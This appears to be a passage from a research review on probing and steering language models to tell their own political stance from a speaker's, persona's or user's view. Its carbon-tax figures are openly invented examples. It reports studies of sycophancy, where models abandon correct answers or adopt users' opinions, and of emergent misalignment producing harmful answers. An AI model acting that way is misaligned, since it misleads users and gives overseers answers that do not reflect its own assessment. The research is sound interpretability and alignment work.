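Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, applied the same logic to different kinds of sycophancy. They steered along each direction and measured the behaviours it wasn't meant to change. A political version of this test would steer the model along the own-stance and speaker directions separately, each time asking it both "Which policy do you favour?" and "What does this senator favour?"

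The prompt should give the senator's biography but not her view on the policy, so that the model has to infer it. The answers should be a choice between two policies with randomly assigned letters, because a direction that only makes "yes" more likely could otherwise pass for a change of stance. The following percentages are invented, for a Republican senator and a carbon tax:

| Push | Model favours the tax | Model says the senator favours it |
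|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 20 |
| Random direction of the same length | 68 | 22 |
| Own stance, toward opposing the tax | 22 | 18 |
| Own stance, toward supporting the tax | 92 | 25 |
| Speaker ideology, toward the left | 73 | 70 |
| Speaker ideology, toward the right | 65 | 6 |

Compared with the random direction, pushing own stance toward opposition changes the model's own answer by 46 points and the senator's by 4, a ratio of 0.09. Pushing speaker ideology to the left changes the senator's answer by 48 points and the model's own by 5, a ratio of 0.10. Both ratios are well below the limit of 0.30 that Steele and colleagues set for their routers.

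The 4-point change would be weak evidence on its own, because the senator's figure starts at 22% and couldn't have fallen much further. The figure has plenty of room to rise under the push toward support, but it rises by only 3 points. Including Democratic senators and policies that the model opposes would give every answer room to move both ways.

Steering shows only that a direction can change an answer. To test whether the model uses the property, the researcher also has to erase it while the model runs and compare the damage with that from erasing a random subspace of the same size. Jiang removed directions one after another until linear probes failed, then ran the models without them. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their relative accuracy, while removing random subspaces reduced it by less than 3%.

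The size of such an effect depends on the eraser. In *LEACE*, removing part-of-speech information from every layer of Meta's LLaMA 7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. A cruder eraser raised the loss to 3.24, and random erasure didn't change it. Jiang's repeated deletion also removes more than necessary. *LEACE* tested it on part of speech in another model, where 20 rounds removed 360 dimensions and still left some of the information readable, while the paper's own method removed 17. For the political test, a more precise eraser makes deleting speaker ideology less likely to damage the model's own stance by accident.

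### Where to intervene

Intervening in the wrong place can miss a real separation. In the painted-cup experiments, the stored colour worked the same way whether it was a belief or a fact, and the model selected between the two at the question. Steele and colleagues warn that a study limited to the colour word would have found no separation.

The same could happen with a carbon tax. At the words "carbon tax", the model might represent an assessment of the policy, such as that it raises fuel prices, and use it for both its own answer and the senator's. Steering at those words might then lower the model's support from 70% to 30% and the support it attributes to the senator from 20% to 5%. The two views would appear to share one signal, even if the model separated them at the question.

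The researcher should repeat each intervention at the last token of the question. She could also use two prompts, the first about a senator and a carbon tax, and the second about a different senator and housing policy. The first ends with "Which policy do you favour?" and the second with "What does this senator favour?" She would then copy a small subspace of the model's activations from the second question into the first. If the subspace selects whose view to report, the model should now give the first senator's likely view of the carbon tax. An answer about housing, or the second senator's position, would mean that the swap had copied content instead.

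The effect of steering also depends on the layer. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) compared all 28 layers of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that handles text, images and sound. Probe accuracy rose with depth and peaked at the end, while steering worked best in the middle-to-late layers and did almost nothing at either end. The researcher should therefore choose a layer by testing steering at a range of layers on one set of claims, then confirm the choice on another set.

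### What each pattern would mean

| Pattern | Probes on balanced data | Erasing one property | Steering at the statement | Intervening at the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate signals | Each near 0.5 on the other label | The other survives | One answer changes | One answer changes |
| One shared signal | Each above 0.5 on both labels | Both disappear | Both answers change | Both answers change |
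| Shared value, separate selection | Varies with position and layer | At the statement, both answers suffer | Both answers change | One answer changes |
| No stable own stance | Few claims get an own-stance label | No own-stance signal to compare | Only the senator's answer changes reliably | Only the senator's answer changes reliably |

If the model treats the Assistant as one more speaker, we would expect a shared value with separate selection. As in the painted-cup experiments, probes alone can't identify this pattern.

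Results could also fall between these rows. The model might give stable answers while the own-stance probe stays near 0.5 on new topics, which would happen if the model's positions had no common linear direction. A reading of 0.5 on a single claim is also ambiguous. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that it may mean the model is uncertain or that the probe can't classify the claim, and an uncalibrated probe doesn't distinguish the two.

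### When a test succeeds for the wrong reason

If the own-stance probe has learned to detect topics instead of stance, its AUC will drop on topics that weren't in its training data, perhaps from 0.84 to 0.55. Steering will then tend to work only on the training topics, or will change what the model writes about instead of the position it takes.

A steering direction that changes only style is harder to notice in free text. Tam's steering sometimes changed the apparent speaker without changing the position, and Zhang's steering shifted judgements of slant in opposite directions in different models. Asking the model to choose between lettered policies helps, because a change in style alone should not change its choice.

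Steering too strongly can produce what looks like a shared signal. As the model's output breaks down, its answers drift toward chance, so its own support for the tax might fall from 70% to 50% while the support it attributes to the senator rises from 20% to 50%. The two answers move in opposite directions, and steering the other way would produce the same drift. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which steers models between languages, measures coherence alongside the intended effect for this reason. A political test should report the share of invalid answers and include unrelated questions, such as what the capital of Australia is.

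Averages can also hide examples that steering moves in the wrong direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found fewer such examples, and larger effects overall, when the activations for the two classes were well separated. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar link between separation and steering across several model families, but cautions that it is only a correlation. If own stance is less clearly separated than speaker ideology, steering at the same strength could have a weaker effect on it. The researcher can adjust the strengths until each direction changes answers to the question it targets by about the same amount, then compare the side effects.

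Finally, an intervention can succeed without revealing how the model works. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied swaps like those in the painted-cup experiments, but used a flexible non-linear map to select which part of the activation to swap. They prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, such a map can make any network appear to carry out any algorithm for the task it solves.

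In one task, a model has to complete "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The swaps changed the answers as the proposed algorithm predicted in 100% of cases, even in language models with random weights. Those models can't do the task, so the algorithm's structure came from the map.

The proof shows only that a suitable map exists, and Sutter and colleagues note that the map may not generalise to new inputs. This problem doesn't arise in the same form when the map is linear, which is one reason to keep the political test linear even if that misses some information. Linear swaps can still mislead. Jiang cites work by Makelov and colleagues (2024) in which a swap changed the output through a normally dormant pathway. The researcher should therefore fit the intervention on some topics and test it on others, then repeat the procedure on a copy of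 the model with random weights. If the swap also appears to separate the senator's view from the model's own in that copy, its success in the trained model is not evidence that the model learned the distinction.

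## What happens to the signals under role-play and user pressure

Suppose an own-stance probe passes these tests on plain questions about a carbon tax. The researcher can then have the model speak as a conservative senator, or have a user announce that the tax is a disaster. Either may well change the model's answers. The model's own stance is by definition independent of personas and users' views, so only a change to the model itself, such as further training, can alter it. A signal for own stance should therefore stay the same in both situations, while a signal for what the model is about to say should change with its answers.

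No published study seems to have run this test on political opinions. The nearest evidence comes from models that play historical characters with outdated beliefs and from models that change their answers under user pressure.

### Characters who believe things that are false

A model playing Charles Darwin in 1882 should accept that light travels through the luminiferous aether, an invisible medium, as scientists of his day did. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested whether such a model also represents the claim as true, using Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 3 8B and 15 personas. Ten were historical figures, such as Darwin, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five were generic characters, such as a 1930s radio engineer.

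For each persona, Anthropic's Claude wrote 120 falsehoods that the persona would have believed and 120 that the persona would have rejected, on matched topics. Both groups are false today, so a truth probe should score them alike if role-play changes only the model's words. If the model takes on the persona's worldview, the scores for the believed falsehoods should move toward "true" while the scores for the rejected ones stay the same.

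The researchers created the personas in four ways:

- a system prompt describing the character's identity, era, style and limits of knowledge;
- up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the prompt, which never name the character;
- fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers;
- character training, in which they wrote a short description of the character's voice and worldview, trained the model to prefer answers that fit it, and then fine-tuned the model on the character's descriptions of itself.

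They compared these with emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one kind of bad content, such as harmful medical advice, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. After such fine-tuning, 6% of their Llama model's answers to open-ended questions were harmful, up from 0% before.

The system prompt was enough to change how Llama spoke. When the researchers asked it for its name, birthplace and so on, it answered in character 100% of the time.

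To compare truth scores across models, Sturgeon and colleagues rescaled each probe's score $s$ using its averages for known true and false statements:

$$z = \frac{s - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}{\bar{s}_{\text{true}} - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}$$

A statement at 0 looks as false as the average false statement, and one at 1 looks as true as the average true one. These are the results for the three kinds of training on Llama:

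| Training | Change in truth score | Defends the claim when challenged | Reasons from the claim later |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Fine-tuning on in-character answers moved the persona's false beliefs only 5% of the way from false to true. They ended at 0.43, so they started at about 0.38. They presumably started that high because outdated science sounds more plausible than ordinary falsehoods.

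The three changes in the table aren't fully comparable. The 0.05 and 0.28 compare the same statements before and after training, but the misaligned model's statements deny or praise historical atrocities. The 0.124 is the difference between the changes for believed and rejected falsehoods, and it comes from layer 30. In that layer, the base model's truth probe, trained on plain text, fell to chance on statements in chat format. In layer 56, where the probe still had an AUC of 0.92, the figure for character training was 0.201 and the equivalent for in-character answers was close to zero. The order of the three methods is therefore better established than the sizes of the gaps.

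To get the behavioural results, the researchers made the model assert a claim and then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." After training on in-character answers, Llama defended 65% of the truths its persona would have accepted but only 14% of the persona's false beliefs. It often withdrew the claim while staying in character. For example, it could keep speaking as Darwin while no longer defending the existence of the aether. The misaligned models also defended harmless control statements at high rates, so part of their 56% defence rate reflects a general reluctance to back down.

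Training can also change the truth direction. In layer 56 of Llama, the cosine between the directions before and after training averaged 0.82 for in-character answers and 0.40 for character training. The effect of character training in that layer was only 0.04 with the original model's probe, compared with 0.201 with a retrained probe. When the researchers kept the original direction but recomputed the averages for true and false statements on the trained model, the effect rose to 0.39, so much of the discrepancy came from the scale rather than the direction. A researcher who applies a frozen political probe to a fine-tuned model should therefore also recompute its scale.

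### What the persona would endorse

Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a probe to tell falsehoods the persona believed from falsehoods it would have rejected. This probe was 95.2% accurate, and its direction had a cosine of −0.003 with the truth direction. On its own, the low cosine is weak evidence that the truth probe picked up very little about what the persona would endorse. The truth probe's average scores are stronger evidence, because they were nearly equal for believed falsehoods (−1.10) and rejected ones (−0.97), compared with +0.41 for truths the persona would have accepted.

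A political test looks for this kind of separation, with a senator's view in place of persona endorsement and the model's own stance in place of truth. But the endorsement probe may have learned a difference between the texts. The instructions for the falsehoods the persona believed asked for superseded theories and real misconceptions of the period, while the instructions for the falsehoods it rejected allowed invented historical events. A probe that detected old-fashioned theories could have scored well without representing any persona.

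A better test would use the same statement with two personas, so that only the persona could explain a difference in the probe's reading. For example, the statement could be that the Sun goes round the Earth, which an Athenian chronicler would have believed and Darwin would not. A political version could pair one claim about a carbon tax with a conservative persona and a progressive one.

The persona's beliefs did have some effect on the truth signal. In layer 30, the system prompt lowered Llama's average truth score for every kind of statement, but by 1.88 for falsehoods the persona rejects and only 0.91 for falsehoods it believes. Sturgeon and colleagues call this difference "protection". In layer 56, protection was 0.86 for the system prompt and 0.93 for fine-tuning on in-character answers, and positive for all 15 personas in both cases. These are raw probe scores, so they can't be compared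 with the 0.05 in the table. On Qwen, using the 0-to-1 scale, protection under the system prompt was only 0.033 and was positive for nine of the 15 personas.

Some of the protection on Llama may not depend on the particular persona. With 32 facts in the prompt, protection was 0.88 when they were biographical facts that matched the persona, 0.67 when they were biographical facts from other personas, and 0.33 when they were neutral facts. Those figures come from layer 30, where the probe is unreliable in chat format. On Qwen, whose probe worked well in chat format, only the matching biographies produced protection.

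The system prompt also lowered the truth score of simple facts by 2.38, more than it lowered the scores of falsehoods. Someone looking only at the raw scores might conclude that the model had stopped believing simple facts. A political persona could similarly shift all of an own-stance probe's scores, so researchers need to compare claims within each condition.

### Why facts may not stand in for political values

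A persona prompt could shift a model's political positions more easily than its knowledge of physics if those positions have less support in its training data. Modern sources disagree about carbon taxes, but they agree that there is no luminiferous aether, so a persona that believes in the aether contradicts all of them.

*Persona Perspectives* (2026) applied fixed probes for truth and moral acceptability to contested liberal stances. With no system prompt, the probes classified most of the stances as true or acceptable. A liberal persona raised the median probability of "true" from 86% to 98% on one truth probe and from 68% to 75% on another. A conservative persona moved the same stances toward "untrue" and "unacceptable". Since the probes were fixed, the personas must have changed the model's activations.

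One explanation is that the model's positions on contested issues change with its persona, while its knowledge of settled facts mostly doesn't. Another is that a truth probe applied to an opinion detects the view of whoever is speaking. The second is plausible because, as Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out, a two-category probe must classify even a contested claim as true or false. Without labels for the model's own stance, we can't rule out either explanation.

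The persona may also change the side effects of steering. *Persona Perspectives* used how closely directions aligned to predict how far steering along one would spill over onto the others. For spillover under the conservative persona, the correlation with alignment was 0.74 when alignment was measured under that same persona, 0.64 when it was measured with the default assistant, and 0.57 when it was measured under the liberal persona. A direction that changes only the model's own answers in the default setting may have more side effects when the model speaks as a conservative.

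### When the user has an opinion

Models also change their answers to suit users. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) defines sycophancy as changing an answer because the user stated a belief. Agreement alone doesn't count, because the model might have given the same answer anyway. Measuring sycophancy therefore requires a neutral version of each question for comparison.

Vennemeyer and colleagues studied whether sycophantic agreement differs internally from genuine agreement. If a user says that 18 − 12 is 5 and asks for the answer, a model that says 5 is agreeing sycophantically. If the user says 6 and the model says 6, the agreement is genuine. The researchers used only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt.

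In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in layers 2–10, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, and the directions partly realigned from layer 30. Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the model represents the two kinds of agreement separately.

The same pattern could arise without any signal specific to sycophancy. Suppose the model has one signal of strength $A$ for agreeing with the user and another, at right angles to it, of strength $T$ for whether the user's claim is true. If all four combinations of agreement and truth are equally common, the direction for genuine agreement is proportional to $(A, T)$ and the direction for sycophantic agreement to $(A, -T)$. Their cosine is

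$$\frac{A^2 - T^2}{A^2 + T^2}.$$

The cosine is close to 1 when the truth signal is weak and falls to 0 when the two signals are equally strong, so a model that develops a truth signal in its middle layers would produce this result. That would still be encouraging for a political test, because the model would keep representing "18 − 12 is 5" as false while agreeing with it. A signal for the model's own stance should similarly keep registering support for a carbon tax while the model tells a user that the tax is a disaster.

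Steering on these simple questions doesn't settle whether there are two agreement signals. Before steering, the model agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones, so a general push toward agreement could only increase sycophantic agreement, and a push away from it could only reduce genuine agreement. Harder tests are more informative. On questions that invite misconceptions, where the model initially agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its answers, steering along the sycophantic direction affected sycophantic agreement 4.5 times as much as the other behaviours. In longer conversations built on false assumptions, steering along the sycophantic direction made the model give in an average of 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 turns for the genuine direction.

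These experiments all concern claims with a correct answer. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared them with opinions. In their factual conversations, the assistant corrects a false claim, the user objects, and a sycophantic model accepts the claim after all. In the opinion conversations, the assistant starts from a neutral position and ends up endorsing the user's view as its own. The researchers trained a probe on each kind and tested it on both:

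| Model | Trained on facts, tested on opinions (AUC) | Trained on opinions, tested on facts (AUC) | Cosine between steering directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.61 | 0.70 | −0.11 |

Each probe scored at least 0.91 on new examples of the kind of sycophancy it was trained on, so probes can detect both kinds in both models. The two kinds look similar in Gemma but largely distinct in Llama. Steering showed the same pattern. In Llama, directions learned from the same kind of sycophancy changed its rate by 22 and 59 percentage points, compared with 11 and 19 for directions learned from the other kind. At least in Llama, we may therefore learn little about how the model gives in on politics from how it gives in on facts.

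The opinion conversations don't test whether the model's own stance persists under user pressure. GPT-5-mini wrote the neutral first reply, so the model under study was abandoning a position that another model had written for it. The researchers also recorded activations at the end of the final reply, where a probe can detect that the model has just given in. A test of the model's own stance would use opinions that conflict with its labelled positions and record activations before it answers.

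When a model writes out its reasoning, reading its signals once before the answer may not be enough. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) gave four such models science questions along with a user's wrong suggestion. In one case, the user described how a tsunami destroyed a grandmother's village, then suggested tidal waves as the answer to a question about plate boundaries. The model favoured the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, until its fifth sentence mentioned the village, and then it switched to the user's suggestion.

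Duszenko had a model complete its reasoning many times with and without each sentence, to find sentences that changed the share of correct answers by at least 50 percentage points. In one of the four models, 87% of the reasoning traces that ended in agreement with the user contained such a sentence, compared with 13% of those that ended correctly. Duszenko concludes that sycophancy develops as the model writes rather than being fixed by the prompt. If political sycophancy develops the same way, a probe applied at the end of the question could show an unchanged stance even though the answer will agree with the user. Applying the probe at several points in the reasoning as well could detect the later change.

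A model that shifts toward a user's opinion may also shift toward opinions from other sources. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models often adopt a claim from the prompt whether or not the user believes it. When an apparently reliable source contradicted the user, models more often sided with the source. An intervention that reduced sycophancy also made models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. So if a user's opinion changes the output of a probe for the model's own stance, the researcher should check whether the same opinion attributed to a newspaper changes it too.

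### The user's politics and the user's opinion

As Törnberg and Schimmel found, a model can adapt to a user's politics without being given the user's opinion on the question. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models short news items based on 450 policy dilemmas and asked for an opinion. Some prompts described the user as belonging to one of nine political groups identified by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. Others included a first-person argument from the user, both the description and the argument, or neither. Three judge models scored each response from −10 (left) to 10 (right).

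Both kinds of information moved the answers, but usually not in the same models. The researchers measured the difference between the largest pull to the right and the largest pull to the left:

| Model | User's political identity | User's stated opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Across all 13 models, the two measures had a rank correlation of −0.76. Kimi even moved away from the user's stated opinion, the reverse of sycophancy. A test that used only stated opinions would not detect how strongly Kimi responds to the user's identity.

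With both identity and opinion in the prompt, the models' scores moved by 3.8–7.1 points on average, less than the sum of the separate effects, which was 6.6–10.5 points. The limits of the scale may explain part of this, since an answer that is already far to the right has little room to move further.

The models sometimes responded more to the user's group than to what the user said. When a user from a group called Committed Conservatives made a left-leaning argument, Kimi moved 6.9 points to the right and GPT-OSS-120B moved 6.8. The judges agreed less with one another when both the group and an argument were present, so the exact sizes of these shifts are uncertain. But their direction suggests that these models relied on a belief they attributed to the group, even though the user had just said something different.

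Fu and colleagues then gave five of the models a political persona. The persona substantially affected the models' initial answers, explaining 11–25% of the variation in scores, but it barely affected how far the user could move them, explaining at most 1.3% of the variation in the size of the shift. A conservative persona therefore does little to stop a progressive user from shifting a model's answers.

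These results describe only the model's answers, and the prompt encouraged some adaptation by telling the model it was writing an analysis for a user with the given background. Only a probe could show whether the model's own-stance signal also changes when it tailors its answer to the reader.

### Running one probe under several conditions

The practical rule is to train the own-stance probe on neutral prompts, freeze it, and run it on the same claims under several conditions:

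- no persona and no information about the user;
- a persona or user with an irrelevant description, such as a keen gardener;
- a persona whose views conflict with the model's;
- a user who argues against the model's position;
- a user who reveals only a political identity;
- a newspaper that makes the user's argument.

The irrelevant descriptions show how much any added text affects the probe. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which tests whether analyses of international conflicts change with the user's nationality, includes a neutral user for the same reason. It also scores each answer +1 if it shifts toward the user's side, −1 if it shifts away, and 0 otherwise, then averages the scores. If 40 answers out of 100 shift toward the user and 10 shift away, the average is 0.3. Separating the two directions would identify a model like Kimi, which a measure of total change would count as sycophantic.

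Claims on which the model and the persona disagree show most clearly whose view the probe tracks. Suppose the model supports 100 claims that the persona opposes and opposes another 100 that the persona supports, and the probe has an AUC of 0.84 for the model's own stance under neutral prompts. If the AUC is still about 0.84 under the persona prompt, the probe still tracks the model's own stance. An AUC of about 0.16 means that it now tracks the persona's stance, and 0.5 means that it tracks neither. A persona prompt might also lower all the probe's scores by the same amount, but this wouldn't change the AUC.

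| With a persona | With an opinionated user | What the probe may be tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | The model's own stance, or a fixed property of the claims |
| Follows the persona | Holds | The view of the character the model is playing |
| Holds | Follows the user | The user's view, or a position the model has revised during the conversation |
| Follows the persona | Follows the user | The coming answer, or any view stated in the prompt |
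| Falls to 0.5 | Falls to 0.5 | A pattern that exists only under neutral prompts |

A probe's output can stay the same under role-play and user pressure even if the probe doesn't track the model's own stance. If a left-leaning model plays an ordinary conservative, nearly all the claims that the model supports and the persona opposes will lean left. A probe that detects only a claim's lean would then seem to track the model's stance under every condition, because neither the persona nor the user changes the claim. The persona should therefore have mixed views. For example, if the model supports both a carbon tax and hiring more police, the persona could oppose both, so that a claim's lean no longer predicts the model's stance.

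If the probe follows the persona but not the user, the result fits the persona selection model, since the new character would have taken the Assistant's place. We would also expect this result from the probes that Kim and colleagues trained on prompts for statements by named lawmakers. Such a probe could still help predict what the model will say in character, but it couldn't reveal a stance that persists underneath the role.

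The researcher also has to compare the probe's readings with the model's answers. If the answers change but the readings don't, the model is probably expressing a view that doesn't match its own-stance signal. If neither changes, the model may not have adopted the persona. A simple check is to ask the model who it is. *Many Are My Names* (2026) offers an internal check, using the direction from the default Assistant's average activation to the model's average activation during role-play. A reading close to the Assistant's along this direction would suggest that the model hadn't adopted the role.

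If a persona was created by training, the researcher should first relabel the model's own stance, because the training may have changed it. If the trained model now opposes a carbon tax however the question is worded, a probe whose output moves from "supports" to "opposes" is correctly tracking the model's own stance.
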